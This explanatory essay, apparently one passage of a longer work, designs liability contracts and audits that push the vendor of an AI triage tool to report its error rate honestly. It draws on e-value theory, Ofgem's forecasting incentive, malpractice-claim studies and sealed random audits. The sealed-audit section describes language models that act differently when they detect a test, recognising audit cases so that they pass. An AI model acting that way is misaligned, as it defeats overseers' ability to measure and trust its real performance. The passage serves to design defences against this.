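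The score E is an e-value if it is never negative and its average is at most one for every tool that fails the standard. Bates and colleagues prove that failing tools cannot profit on average exactly when E is an e-value. The proof is short:

- Suppose E is an e-value. A company with a failing tool pays C and gets back C × E, so its average profit is C × (average of E − 1). The average of E is at most one, so this profit is at most zero.
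- Now suppose no failing tool can profit on average. The average of C × E is then at most C for every such tool, and dividing by C shows that the average of E is at most one. Since a reward cannot be negative, neither can E, which makes it an e-value.

A regulator seldom knows how many applicants will have bad products. If a bad product can make even a small profit on average, applicants could submit enough of them to do more harm than the good products do good. Bates and colleagues prove that, for this reason, a regulator who wants the best worst-case result must use e-value contracts.

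They also checked whether simplified versions of US drug approval meet this condition, assuming testing costs $50 million and an approved drug earns $10 billion. If approval requires two successful trials, a company expects to lose $44 million by submitting a placebo. If one success in two trials is enough, it expects to gain $444 million. The calculation leaves out lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation, which would discourage bluffing.

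The theory also assumes that the company knows the quality of its product. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes a later model in which the company has only a private belief about quality, which it updates as results come in. A risk-averse company with a failing tool still has no reason to apply, but some risk-averse companies with good tools may not apply either.

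### Why good tools still exaggerate

Suppose the hospital requires an error rate below 2% and tests each tool on 200 recorded cases. A common e-value is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the test result at the claimed error rate divided by its probability at 2%. If the triage company claims a rate r, each correct case multiplies its stake by (1 − r)/0.98, and each error multiplies it by r/0.02. If the tool's true rate is 2%, the average multiplier per case is one, so the company breaks even on average whatever rate it claims. If the true rate is higher, the average is below one.

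Now consider a rival tool with a true error rate of 1%. The rewards below are in multiples of the stake.

| Errors in 200 cases | Chance at a true rate of 1% | Reward for claiming 1% | Reward for claiming 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 7.6 | 57 |
| 1 | 27% | 3.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 27% | 1.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 or more | 14% | below 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | | 2.8 | 7.6 |

Each average is the stake's average multiplier per case, raised to the power of 200 for the 200 cases. With an honest claim, the multiplier is 0.99 × (0.99/0.98) + 0.01 × (0.01/0.02), or about 1.0051, which gives 2.8. With a claim of zero errors, it is 0.99/0.98, or about 1.0102, which gives 7.6. A company that claimed zero would lose its whole stake 87% of the time, but any company that cares only about its average profit would still make that claim if its true rate were between 0% and 2%.

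*Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) finds the same problem when the test measures a quantity that follows a bell curve. Every company whose product exceeds the standard prefers to claim a larger effect, so if the rules cap the claim, they all claim the maximum.

How much the company exaggerates depends on its attitude to risk. A company that maximised the average logarithm of its reward would claim exactly 1%, because taking logarithms turns the likelihood ratio into a logarithmic scoring rule. But a hospital cannot count on its suppliers to have exactly that attitude.

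A larger choice of contracts doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the hospital allows any e-value and the company can earn at most R. Bates and colleagues show that the company will choose a contract that pays R if the evidence passes a threshold and nothing otherwise. A tool exactly at the standard would pass with probability C/R. When the evidence is a count of errors, the threshold is the same for every company that beats the standard, since fewer errors are always better evidence. A company with a 0.5% error rate and one with a 1.5% rate would therefore choose the same contract. The hospital would learn only that both expect to meet the standard, which may be enough for approval but not for deciding how many nurses to assign.

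### Menus that also reveal what the company believes

*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* describes a way to separate companies by offering them different tests at different fees. Suppose a company earns $100,000 if its tool passes. A lenient test passes 90% of good tools and 20% of bad ones, and costs $46,000 to enter. A strict test passes 60% of good tools and 5% of bad ones, and costs $22,000.

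| Company's estimate of the chance that its tool is bad | Average profit, lenient test | Average profit, strict test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $30,000 | $27,000 | Lenient |
| 60% | $2,000 | $5,000 | Strict |
| 80% | −$12,000 | −$6,000 | Neither |

A company that expects to pass will pay more for the lenient test. A company with doubts chooses a lower fee, and one that expects to fail does not take part.

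To build a menu with a contract for every possible belief, the hospital draws a curve of the profit it would leave a company at each level of doubt. The curve must fall as doubt grows, but less and less steeply. Each contract is a tangent to the curve, as in the quadratic schedule but with profits in place of costs. The paper proves that every menu that separates companies by belief has this form. It also shows that the hospital can make the extra cost of such a menu over a single contract as small as it likes, because confident companies gain mainly from an easier test rather than from cash. If the market sets the rewards instead of the hospital, however, the menu may separate only some beliefs, and the extra cost no longer shrinks towards zero.

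The design assumes that tools come in only two qualities and that the hospital knows how often tools of each quality pass each test. The design reveals the company's estimate of the chance that its tool is bad, not the tool's error rate. A company that already knows its tool's error rate has no such uncertainty to reveal.

Ramdas constructs menus that elicit the rate itself. With one test case, it is impossible to do this if every contract also pays as much as it safely can, meaning that no other e-value pays at least as much in every outcome and more in some. All good companies then prefer the same contract. A quadratic penalty would restore honesty, but only with contracts that pay less than they safely could. With two independent cases, the conflict disappears. Let X and Y be 1 if the tool gets the first and second case right and 0 if it gets them wrong, and let m be the claimed accuracy.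 For a required accuracy of 98%, the score is

E = 1 + k(X − 0.98)(1 + mY)/√(1 + m²),

where k is a positive constant small enough to keep E from becoming negative. If the true accuracy is a, the average score is

1 + k(a − 0.98)(1 + ma)/√(1 + m²).

For a failing tool, a − 0.98 is zero or negative, so the average is at most one whatever the company claims. This keeps bad tools out. For a good tool, the average is highest when m equals a, so the company does best by making an honest claim.

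The reward for honesty is tiny at low error rates. If the hospital multiplies the scores from 100 pairs of cases, a company with a 1% error rate and a $1 million stake loses only about $35 on average by claiming zero errors. Ramdas's general theorem also allows a block of cases to replace each single case, which can make the reward much larger. The hospital could judge whether the tool beats the standard by checking whether it made any errors in the first hundred cases. It could then score the claim on whether the second hundred were free of errors. At a 1% error rate, the chance of that is 37%. The same lie would then cost about $19,000, but the honest company's average profit would fall from about $1.7 million to about $200,000.

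In the block version, if the first hundred cases contain an error, another error in the second hundred slightly raises the payment. The hospital should therefore use recorded cases, where an error cannot hurt anyone.

Both papers assume that companies maximise average profit, and Ramdas leaves other attitudes to risk for future work. The company must also choose its claim before seeing the data, or it could report whatever the test found. The experiment must be verifiable too. Ramdas calls strategic manipulation of the data "arguably impossible to handle", so a hospital should not let the supplier choose or label the test cases.

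Ramdas's menus also depend on the claim affecting nothing except the reward. In the earlier example, each percentage point of claimed accuracy added €500,000 a year in sales, far more than a penalty of $19,000. A hospital could reduce the incentive to overstate accuracy by keeping the claim confidential, so the supplier cannot use it in advertisements.

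## How truth-telling contracts have worked in practice

Ofgem's menu of contracts was a long test of the theory with real money. The companies that run Britain's gas and electricity networks are largely monopolies, so every few years Ofgem decides how much revenue each may collect. A company knows its future costs better than Ofgem does. If it expects to spend £1 billion, it has reason to forecast £1.2 billion, win a generous budget and keep part of whatever it doesn't spend. To counter this, Ofgem introduced a sliding scale of payments in 2004, later known as the Information Quality Incentive, which at first covered only capital spending.

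Network companies gain by forecasting too much spending, whereas the triage company gains by claiming too few errors.

### Three payments from one forecast

The CMA's *British Gas Trading Limited v The Gas and Electricity Markets Authority* (2015), a ruling by the UK's competition authority, describes the version that Ofgem designed for local electricity networks from 2015 to 2023. Ofgem expressed each company's forecast as a percentage of its own estimate of efficient costs. That ratio determined three things:

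- The share of savings the company kept. A company that forecast 100 kept 60% of any underspend and bore 60% of any overspend. The share fell by half a percentage point for each extra point forecast.
- The company's allowance, which gave 75% weight to Ofgem's estimate and 25% to the company's forecast.
- An upfront payment, which rewarded low forecasts and penalised high ones.

The table shows the published payoffs for a company that expects to spend 100, exactly what Ofgem estimates. The figures are rounded.

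| Forecast | Allowance | Share of savings kept | Gain before upfront payment | Upfront payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 97.5 | 65% | −1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 60% | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 105 | 101.25 | 58% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 110 | 102.5 | 55% | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 120 | 105 | 50% | 2.5 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| 130 | 107.5 | 45% | 3.4 | −3.9 | −0.6 |

A company that forecasts 130 gets an allowance of 107.5, spends 100 and keeps 45% of the remaining 7.5, or 3.4. Without the upfront payment, this would be the most profitable forecast in the table. But at this forecast the upfront payment is a penalty of 3.9, which turns the gain into a loss and makes the honest forecast of 100 the best choice.

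The 75/25 weighting made no difference to any of this, because the upfront payment offset the extra money that the weighting gave companies for higher forecasts. Ofgem's workshop slides, *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), show that the same payoffs are possible without the weighting.

### The price of a modest exaggeration

Forecasting 105 instead of 100 costs the company only 0.1, and forecasting 110 costs 0.2. As in the quadratic schedule, the loss grows with the square of the exaggeration, so exaggerating by d points costs 0.0025 × d². For a company with £1 billion of spending, inflating the forecast by £50 million costs about £600,000, and inflating it by £100 million costs £2.5 million.

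Other versions gave companies an even weaker incentive to forecast accurately. Under the gas distribution version, a company that forecast £105 million and then spent £85 million earned £12.1 million, according to Ofgem. An accurate forecast would have earned it £12.4 million.

Ofgem considered a stronger version, in which a company that forecast 70 would keep 80% of its savings and one that forecast 130 would keep 20%. The same £20 million exaggeration would then cost the company £2 million. But a company that overstated its costs by 15% would still lose only about 1% of its spending.

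The penalty for lying can't be raised much further, because it depends on how steeply the company's share of its savings falls, and that share has to stay between 0% and 100%. Even if the share fell from 100% to 0% over that range of forecasts, a 15% exaggeration would cost the company just under 2%. A company with a 0% share would also have no reason to make any savings.

### Ratios above 100

Ten of the fourteen local electricity networks, owned by five groups, went through the scheme for 2015 to 2023. Ofgem had approved the plans of the other four early. The final ratios, which compare each group's forecast with Ofgem's estimate, ran from 103.8 for Electricity North West to 113.4 for UK Power Networks. They don't measure how much each group exaggerated, because that depends on what the group itself expected to spend.

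Ofgem's estimate was also demanding. It started from the cheapest quarter of the fourteen networks, so about ten would have had ratios above 100 even if every forecast had been honest. After the companies submitted their plans, Ofgem lowered its estimate again because it decided that they could save more through smart-grid technology and would pay less for wages and materials than they had assumed. These two changes cut allowances by about £750 million and left every network with a ratio above 100.

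The companies now faced upfront penalties of about £290 million in total. Ofgem thought this unfair and relaxed the scale, which reduced the total to £3 million. British Gas, which pays network charges and passes them on to its customers, appealed. The CMA agreed that Ofgem could make an adjustment but found this one too generous, and its correction reduced the companies' revenue by about £105 million.

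A uniform bonus does not change which forecast pays best, and the companies had already submitted these forecasts, so British Gas and Ofgem argued about the effect on the next round. British Gas said that companies would learn to expect leniency, while Ofgem said that without the adjustment they would learn that promised rewards could be withdrawn. The same dispute could arise if the hospital changed its definition of a harmful error after the triage company had made its claim. The contract should therefore specify in advance what happens to the bill if the counting method changes.

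### Forecasts compared with spending

A better test of honesty is to compare forecasts with what the companies later spent. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Framework Consultation* (2018) made that comparison partway through the period, using actual spending up to then and updated forecasts for the rest. (RIIO is Ofgem's name for its system of setting revenues.) The electricity companies' original forecasts were on average 15% above what they were on course to spend. In gas distribution, the gap was over 20%.

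Ofgem estimated that the electricity companies could have earned roughly £100 million more by forecasting accurately. The formula above gives almost the same figure, since a 15% exaggeration costs 0.56% of spending, or about £98 million on the £17.45 billion that Ofgem allowed them. That is about £2.5 million per year for each of the five groups over eight years.

These gaps don't prove that anyone lied either, but deliberate padding probably explains an unknown share of them. Some companies may have found savings they had not foreseen, and Ofgem acknowledged that part of the gap could reflect efficiency. Labour and material prices also rose more slowly than expected. But errors of this kind should sometimes go the other way, and Ofgem had seen companies over-forecast in one price control after another.

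### Why Ofgem gave up on the scheme

By July 2018, Ofgem had concluded in its *RIIO-2 Framework* (2018) that the scheme did not work "in the way intended". It gave its fullest reasons that December in its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2018).

The most damaging problem was that companies could influence the estimate Ofgem judged them against, because Ofgem built its view of efficient costs partly from their plans. During the British Gas appeal, the companies told the CMA that they had cut their revised plans by £743 million and that this had led Ofgem to lower its estimate by £625 million. They meant this as evidence of the scheme's benefits, but it also suggests that higher plans would have produced a higher estimate.

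A company has reason to exaggerate its forecast even if the forecast only weakly influences Ofgem's estimate. Suppose the company expects a tenth of any exaggeration to end up in the estimate. Each point added to the estimate is worth about 0.6 to the company, and a small exaggeration costs it almost nothing. A company that expected to spend 100 would then do best by forecasting about 112. The quadratic schedule had the same problem when a lower claim brought in extra sales.

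Ofgem also doubted that companies seek only to maximise expected profit. A company that fears overspending may prefer a padded budget even if that means earning a little less on average. Managers may care more about beating a target than about the payoff table, and Ofgem had seen no evidence that companies tied their managers' pay to accurate forecasts. The scheme was also hard to explain inside a company. In a separate water case, the CMA had described such schemes as "complicated regulatory mechanisms that are vulnerable to misinterpretation".

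Nearly all the network companies wanted to keep the scheme. They argued that Ofgem had ignored specific reasons why spending had come in below forecast. They suggested publishing the payoff table before companies submitted their plans, simplifying it, and making the rewards differ more between companies. Cadent's *Renewing the RIIO Framework*, the response of a large gas distributor, asked for a "strengthened IQI". Two companies preferred a fixed share of savings for everyone. The companies had an interest in keeping the scheme, which other respondents considered too generous. But Ofgem had no comparison group and admitted it could not know what the companies would have forecast without the scheme.

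The triage tool need not share the problem with Ofgem's estimate. The hospital can check the company's claim against a count of errors, so it can penalise a false claim without estimating the error rate itself. However, it could need such an estimate after all if its lump-sum refund depended on the claim. Suppose the hospital refunded all but €1 million of the expected bill for an honest company with the claimed rate. By claiming 3% instead of its true 2%, the triage company would add €1 million to its bill under the quadratic schedule and €5 million to its refund, a net gain of €4 million.

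### What replaced it

Ofgem proposed two replacements for use in the 2021 to 2026 price control of gas and electricity transmission companies and gas distributors. The first, a Business Plan Incentive, would reward or penalise each company by up to 2% of spending, based on the costs and quality of its plan. The second would tie the share of savings a company kept to how well Ofgem could estimate its costs independently.

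Ofgem illustrated the second idea with a company that plans to spend 1,000. Ofgem can check 600 of that against past spending or other companies, so it assigns that part a share of 50%. It cannot check the remaining 400, so that part gets a share of 0%. The company keeps the weighted average, 30%, of any savings. This makes padding the unverifiable part of the plan less profitable, but it also gives the company less reason to save money. The old scheme, by contrast, had tried to get the company to report costs honestly where Ofgem could not estimate them well itself.

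The final decision, Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), dropped a plan to make companies compete for a shared pot of rewards, partly to keep the system simple. It also replaced some forecasts, such as those for labour and construction prices, with published indices. Ofgem still expected companies to beat their allowances, so it took this into account when setting their shareholders' return. That resembles the hospital's option of adding a correction to every claimed error rate. Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-ED2 framework decision* reports that Ofgem proposed the same combination of a Business Plan Incentive and shares based on its confidence in the costs for the local electricity networks, whose next price control began in 2023.

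### The Soviet reform and the ratchet

Much less is known about the Soviet bonus scheme, in which factories chose their own targets. It was compulsory for every enterprise, but the changeover was slow, and some factories were still switching when Weitzman wrote about it in 1976. Sporadic reports suggested that some enterprises had trouble understanding the procedure and that planners were unsure how strictly to apply it after unexpected events. Weitzman called the scheme "a clever innovation" but found its economic effect difficult to assess and wanted to see how it worked in practice before judging it.

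He also identified a problem that his formula for the best target leaves out. Soviet planners used each year's output to set the next year's target, a practice called the ratchet principle. A factory that did unusually well could expect a harder target, so it had reason to hold back. The reform fixed the bonus terms for five years, which delayed the penalty for good results but did not remove it.

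The hospital could create a ratchet by accident. Suppose the triage company can spend €1 million to cut its error rate from 2% to 1.9%, which would lower its bill under the quadratic schedule by about €600,000 a year. If the hospital reduces the lump sum by the same amount a year later, the company keeps only one year's saving. It will therefore reject the improvement, even though the lower bills would cover the expense in less than two years. If the lump sum stays fixed for five years, the company keeps about €3 million and makes the improvement.

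A long freeze is also costly, because the hospital keeps paying a lump sum designed for a worse tool. Ofgem, facing the same choice, shortened its price controls from eight years to five and considered resetting cost allowances within that period, which every network company strongly opposed.

### Laboratory tests

Company forecasts are difficult to judge because nobody else knows what the company believed. In a laboratory, the experimenter can tell participants the true probability and see whether they report it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) did this in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* to test the binarized scoring rule, a version of the quadratic score in which a better score raises the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the amount of money paid. This removes the usual reason for cautious people to misstate their beliefs, since everyone should want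 the best chance of winning.

When participants had full information about the incentives, more than 40% of their reports of the known probability were false, and only about 15% of participants told the truth every time. The false reports tended to be too close to 50%. Participants were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the numbers and told them only that honesty gave them the best chance of winning. In a separate test, participants chose directly among the payoffs the rule offers, and most did not choose the one the theory predicts.

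A small example suggests why participants may misreport even when honesty gives them the best chance of winning. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening. Under the usual quadratic formula, an honest report wins the prize with probability 36% if the event happens and 96% if it does not. Reporting 30% changes these figures to 51% and 91%. The false report gains 15 percentage points in the first case and loses 5 in the second, but the second case is four times as likely, so the overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%. A participant who does not weight the two cases correctly will choose the wrong report, and the drop is too small for them to learn much from the mistake.

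A company has accountants and much more money at stake, so it may do better than laboratory participants. But it cannot sign a liability contract without seeing the prices, so the hospital cannot copy the treatment that produced the most honesty. The hospital could at least list, next to the price table, the expected annual bill for each combination of claimed and true error rates, so that the company would not have to do the calculation that participants seem to have got wrong.

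## Defining, sampling and counting harmful errors

No matter how well the company understands its bill, it does best by claiming the number of errors it expects the hospital to count. So the contract has to specify how the hospital counts errors before the two can agree on a price.

### What counts as an error, and who decides

The triage contract can borrow its definition of harm from research on hospital safety. *Excess length of stay and economic consequences of adverse events*, a Dutch study, counted an injury as an adverse event if it was unintended, was caused by healthcare rather than the patient's illness, and led to a longer stay, disability or death. For the triage tool, reviewers would also have to find that the ranking was wrong and that it caused the injury. If the tool ranks a patient with a heart attack too low and a nurse moves the patient up in time, the patient is not harmed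 and the company owes nothing. The amount the company owes therefore depends partly on the nurses, so the contract can set a minimum staffing level and require a separate log of the rankings that nurses corrected.

Reviewers also need a standard for the correct ranking. They could use the final diagnosis, but some heart attacks look like indigestion to every doctor who sees them. They could instead use the ranking a competent triage nurse would have given with the same information. The Dutch reviewers used a similar standard when they decided whether an injury was preventable by asking whether care had fallen below the level currently expected. Either standard works as long as the company's claim and the hospital's count use the same one.

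The contract should define harmful errors without requiring negligence. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined hospital records in New York State, Leape (1991) found that negligence caused 17% of adverse events during surgery but 70% of those in the emergency room. Counting only negligent errors would omit 30% of the emergency-room events. It would also bring back the disputes over blame that a fixed table is supposed to avoid.

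In the Dutch study, nurses screened the records for 16 warning signs, and doctors then scored the flagged cases on a six-point scale. A case counted if the doctor thought it more than 50% likely that healthcare had caused the injury. Results can depend heavily on the procedure and the reviewer. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, a review of studies that used similar screening, found that the share of admissions with at least one adverse event ranged from 7% to 69%, and the share of events that reviewers considered preventable ranged from 7% to 93%. Much of this spread probably comes from differences in definitions and reviewers, though some hospitals are also more dangerous than others.

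Even careful reviewers can mismeasure a low error rate. Suppose the triage tool makes 2,000 harmful errors in 100,000 cases, and reviewers miss 10% of them and wrongly count an error in 1% of the other cases. They would count 1,800 real errors and 980 false ones, an apparent rate of 2.8% instead of 2%. The company would then do best to claim 2.8%, and readers would think the tool's error rate was 40% higher than it is. A second, independent review of every case that the first reviewer counted as an error would remove most of the false ones.

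Neither the company nor the hospital should employ the reviewers, because the company gains from a low count and the hospital gains from a high one if it receives the payments. deVadoss concedes that a deployer who controls the judging can corrupt even a random audit, and that only independent reviewers can prevent this.

### Why victims' claims miss most errors

If the hospital counted patients' claims instead of reviewing records, it could miss most of the triage tool's harmful errors. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the records of about 31,000 patients hospitalised in New York in 1984 with the state's malpractice claims. Reviewers found 280 patients injured by negligent care, eight of whom had filed a claim. Weighting the sample to represent the whole state gave an estimated claim rate of 1.53% among such patients. If the triage tool's victims claimed as rarely, its 2,000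 errors would produce about 31 claims, and the tool would appear to err in 0.03% of cases.

In the same study, New York had an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, or 7.6 injuries for each claim. This doesn't mean that about one victim in eight claimed, because most of the matched claims came from patients whom the reviewers did not consider victims of negligence. A hospital that multiplied its claims by 7.6 might get roughly the right number of negligent injuries, but largely from the wrong patients' claims.

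*Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) repeated the exercise with 14,700 records from 1992. Of the patients injured by negligence, 97% did not sue. Eighteen patients in the sample filed claims, and reviewers found no negligence in 14 of those cases. In Colorado, the injured patients who did not sue were more often poor than those who did, and their odds of being 75 or older were about seven times as high.

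A fixed schedule should capture more injuries than the American system, where patients usually need a lawyer and proof of negligence, but it could still miss most of them. Sweden's public insurance compensates avoidable injuries without proof of fault. The two-page form is free, and the law requires staff to tell patients about it. *Patient claims in prosthetic hip infections* (Kasina, Enocson and colleagues, 2018) identified 441 patients who had developed an infection after a hip replacement, an injury the scheme normally covers. Three quarters of them never claimed, although the insurer accepted 96% of the claims it received. Among patients aged 73 or over, 18% claimed, compared with 33% of younger patients.

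Suppose the triage tool's elderly patients, for whom its error rate is 5%, filed claims at the rate of older Swedish patients, and its routine patients filed at the rate of younger ones. The elderly would suffer 1,250 of the 2,000 errors but file only about 225 of roughly 470 claims. Counting claims would make errors among the elderly look like the smaller part of the problem, even though the tool serves that group worst.

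Trends in claims are no more reliable. Norway's patient compensation scheme received about 200 complaints when it began in 1988 and 5,676 in 2018, according to *Compensation claims in pediatric orthopedics in Norway between 2012 and 2018*. This 28-fold increase reflects growing awareness of the scheme rather than an equal rise in harm.

Staff reports are also incomplete. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, from the inspector general of the US health department, checked whether hospitals had recorded the harm that its own reviewers found. The hospitals had failed to record 49% of 299 events among 770 Medicare patients, according to OR Manager's *Nearly half of hospital patient harm events go unreported, OIG reveals* (2025). In many cases staff did not regard the event as harm, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly. HHS OIG also found that hospitals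 had reported only 5 of 15 recorded events that federal or state rules required them to report externally.

Some British telephone companies avoid the problem by paying compensation without waiting for a claim. Before 2019, only about one in seven customers who suffered a late repair, late installation or missed appointment got any compensation, according to the Communications Consumer Panel's *Broadband and landline auto-compensation from Monday 1 April* (2019). Five large providers then agreed to pay fixed amounts automatically. *Improving compensation for landline and broadband customers* (2020), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports that they paid £20.7 million in six months, compared with an estimated £8 million from all providers in a similar period before. Ofcom limited the scheme to failures that it could clearly define and measure. A missed appointment appears in the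 company's own records, but somebody has to check the rankings to find a misranked patient.

### What a price does to reporting

When a company pays a price per error, it saves as much by hiding an error as by preventing one. Under the quadratic schedule, the triage company pays €160 a case if it honestly claims a 2% error rate. If it could conceal half of its errors and claim 1%, it would pay €90 a case and save €7 million a year. Raising the price can compensate for errors that reviewers miss at a steady, known rate, but it also makes deliberate concealment more profitable.

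Workers' compensation insurance has long had this problem. Many systems use experience rating, which bases an employer's premium on its own past losses. According to the Institute for Work & Health, the main Ontario programme, introduced in 1984, gave a firm a rebate if its claims cost less than its industry's average and imposed a surcharge if they cost more. A firm could earn the rebate by making its machines safer or by persuading injured workers not to claim.

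The Institute for Work & Health (2021) tried to measure that persuasion in British Columbia. It surveyed 699 people who said their work had injured them or made them ill in the previous three years. Of those who had lost at least two days of work, 53.7% had not claimed. Most non-claimants gave reasons unrelated to pressure. Forty percent did not know that they were entitled to claim or how to apply, and 36% thought a claim wasn't worth the effort. About 14% mentioned pressure or a fear of trouble.

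The researchers estimated that between 3.7% and 13.0% of the sample experienced claim suppression, meaning an employer's attempts to discourage claims, and thought the lower end more likely. The low figure includes only workers who lost at least two days of work and did not claim because of pressure or fear. The high figure includes everyone whose employer had asked them not to report lost time or had threatened them, whether or not they claimed. Of the employers whom workers accused of suppression, 40.7% ran a bonus scheme for accident-free workplaces, compared with 6.4% of the others.

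Companies can also conceal harm by labeling it as less severe. The team reviewed 1,043 files for injuries recorded as causing no lost working time, and between 4.1% and 12.1% contained signs that the worker had missed work. A similar study in Manitoba produced a range of 14.3% to 35.1%. A triage company facing higher prices for severe harm would have the same reason to argue that a patient's injury was minor.

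These figures show that suppression happens, but not how much of it experience rating causes. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2013) came closer by following 21,558 Ontario firms from 1998 to 2007. In 2004 Ontario made premiums much more sensitive to each firm's claims, and claim rates fell afterwards. The response varied by type of claim and by period, which led Tompa and colleagues to suspect that firms were managing claims as well as hazards. But the change affected every firm at once, so the study had no unaffected firms for comparison. *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs* (Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason, 2006) found that British Columbia's programme reduced short-term disability claims and claims for medical care alone, but had no effect on the costs of most types of claim. This is consistent with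 employers hiding minor injuries, although they may have prevented them instead.

Evidence from California is more favourable to experience rating. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?*, compared employers newly subject to it with unrated employers of similar size in the same industries. Claims relative to payroll fell 17% more among the newly rated employers in the first year, and the effect lasted for the three years studied. Firms whose rating went from better than average to worse than average also reduced their claims more than other rated firms did, and the gap was 8% by the third year. WorkCompCentral reports that an earlier RAND study found losses fell 6% to 9% among newly rated businesses.

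The comparison groups make Zhang and colleagues' study stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it comes from the state's own rating bureau and measures claims rather than injuries. It therefore cannot show whether the fall in claims is "just claim suppression or a real safety impact", as Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury (2012) asked about such findings in *Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance*. It is probably both. To distinguish suppression from a real improvement in safety, a hospital needs a count that the company cannot influence.

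### The sealed audit

Reviewing a random sample of records is an established practice. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a 650-bed Swedish hospital that reviewed 20 randomly chosen records every month for four years. But if the company knows which cases the reviewers will read, it can give those cases extra attention. The tool may also behave differently, and deVadoss cites research showing that language models change their behaviour when they infer that someone is testing them.

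A sealed audit uses real cases, chosen at random, and keeps the choice secret until the system has acted on them. deVadoss's version would work as follows for the triage tool:

1. Before the first patient arrives, an independent auditor draws 400 case numbers at random from the year's 100,000.
2. The auditor publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the list and a secret key. Nobody can work out the list from the code, and the auditor cannot later produce a different list that matches it.
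3. The tool ranks patients as usual.
4. Once the outcomes are known, the reviewers judge the 400 listed cases.
5. The auditor publishes the list and the key, and anyone can check them against the code.

Neither the tool nor the company can tell a listed case from any other, so they cannot treat it better. The error rate in the sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the rate in real use. The records must be locked before anyone reveals the list, or the company could alter the 400 files. The reviewers must also leave no trace that the tool could detect while it is still ranking patients.

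deVadoss calculated how much the secrecy matters for a tool that must have an error rate below 5%. The test covers 400 cases and allows at most 11 errors, which gives a tool exactly at the limit no more than a 2.5% chance of passing. In the unsealed version, the system recognises some audit cases and makes 60% fewer errors on them. The table shows the chance that a tool which should fail will pass.

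| True error rate | Recognises every audit case | Recognises half | Sealed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.743 | 0.087 | 0.002 |
| 8% | 0.371 | 0.005 | below 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.122 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

A hypothetical system with a 6% error rate that recognises every audit case, and is assumed to make 60% fewer errors in those cases, would make errors in only 2.4% of them and so would usually pass. If the system recognised none of the audit cases, an ordinary random audit would work as well as a sealed one.

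The hospital can use the same sample to test whoever vouched for the tool. If a consultant certified an error rate of 1%, the hospital can apply the quadratic score to that figure too.

An audit of 400 cases is large enough to check whether a tool meets a pass mark, but too small to set a bill accurately. Each error in the sample represents 250 over the year, so at €6,000 per error it adds €1.5 million to the estimated bill. The triage tool would average eight errors in such a sample, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so chance alone would typically move the bill by around €4 million. Reviewing 10,000 records would reduce this variation to about €840,000.

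### Small groups of patients

A tool can pass a sealed audit while failing one group of patients badly. In deVadoss's example, the error rate is 15% for a group that makes up 1% of cases and 2% for everyone else. The overall rate is 2.13%, and the tool passes the 400-case audit with probability 0.849. Increasing the audit to 1,600 cases makes the problem worse. The tool is then almost certain to pass, because the auditor gets a more precise estimate of the overall rate, which the group barely affects.

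A separate guarantee for that group requires enough cases from the group. deVadoss calculates that a group whose true error rate is 2% needs 312 audited cases to have an 80% chance of passing. If the auditor samples each patient group in proportion to its size, only one case in 100 comes from this group, so the audit has to cover 31,200 cases. A 400-case audit would include about four cases from the group, too few to support a guarantee.

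The hospital can avoid much of this cost if its records identify the group. A 1% group in the triage example has 1,000 patients a year, and the auditor could draw 312 of them directly and seal that list too. The contract should name such groups beforehand. Otherwise, after seeing the results, the company would pick the groups that passed, and a hospital that wanted to find a failure could search through groups until one failed by chance.

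### Small deployers and short periods

Chance affects a small clinic's observed error rate much more than a large hospital's. The table assumes a true error rate of 2%, independent errors and a perfect count of every case.

| Cases a year | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Range in about 95% of years | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 3.1 | 4 to 16 | 0.8% to 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 14 | 173 to 227 | 1.7% to 2.3% |
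| 100,000 | 2,000 | 44 | 1,913 to 2,087 | 1.9% to 2.1% |

In about one year in fifteen, the clinic would count five errors or fewer, which is the yearly average for a tool with a 1% error rate. Telling a 1% tool from a 2% tool, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other, takes roughly 1,550 cases, or three years at this clinic. The clinic could shorten the wait by pooling its count with other clinics that use the same tool, provided their patients are similar.

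Real errors are not always independent. A software fault might misrank every patient whose records arrive in a certain format until someone notices. If errors come in batches of ten, the standard deviation roughly triples, and even the large hospital's count will vary by about 140 a year.

The contract also has to state how long reviewers wait for harm to appear. Kasina and colleagues followed hip patients for two years because some infections emerge slowly. Harm from a triage error usually shows within days, so a cut-off of perhaps 90 days would catch most of it without delaying the bill too long. An error counts toward the year in which the tool made it, even if the harm appears later. The contract should also say how to count repeated errors. Under the British telephone scheme, a fault that returns within 48 hours of a repair counts as a continuation of the original fault. Similarly, a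 hospital could count a single error when a patient comes back the next day and gets the same wrong ranking.

### What happens after an update

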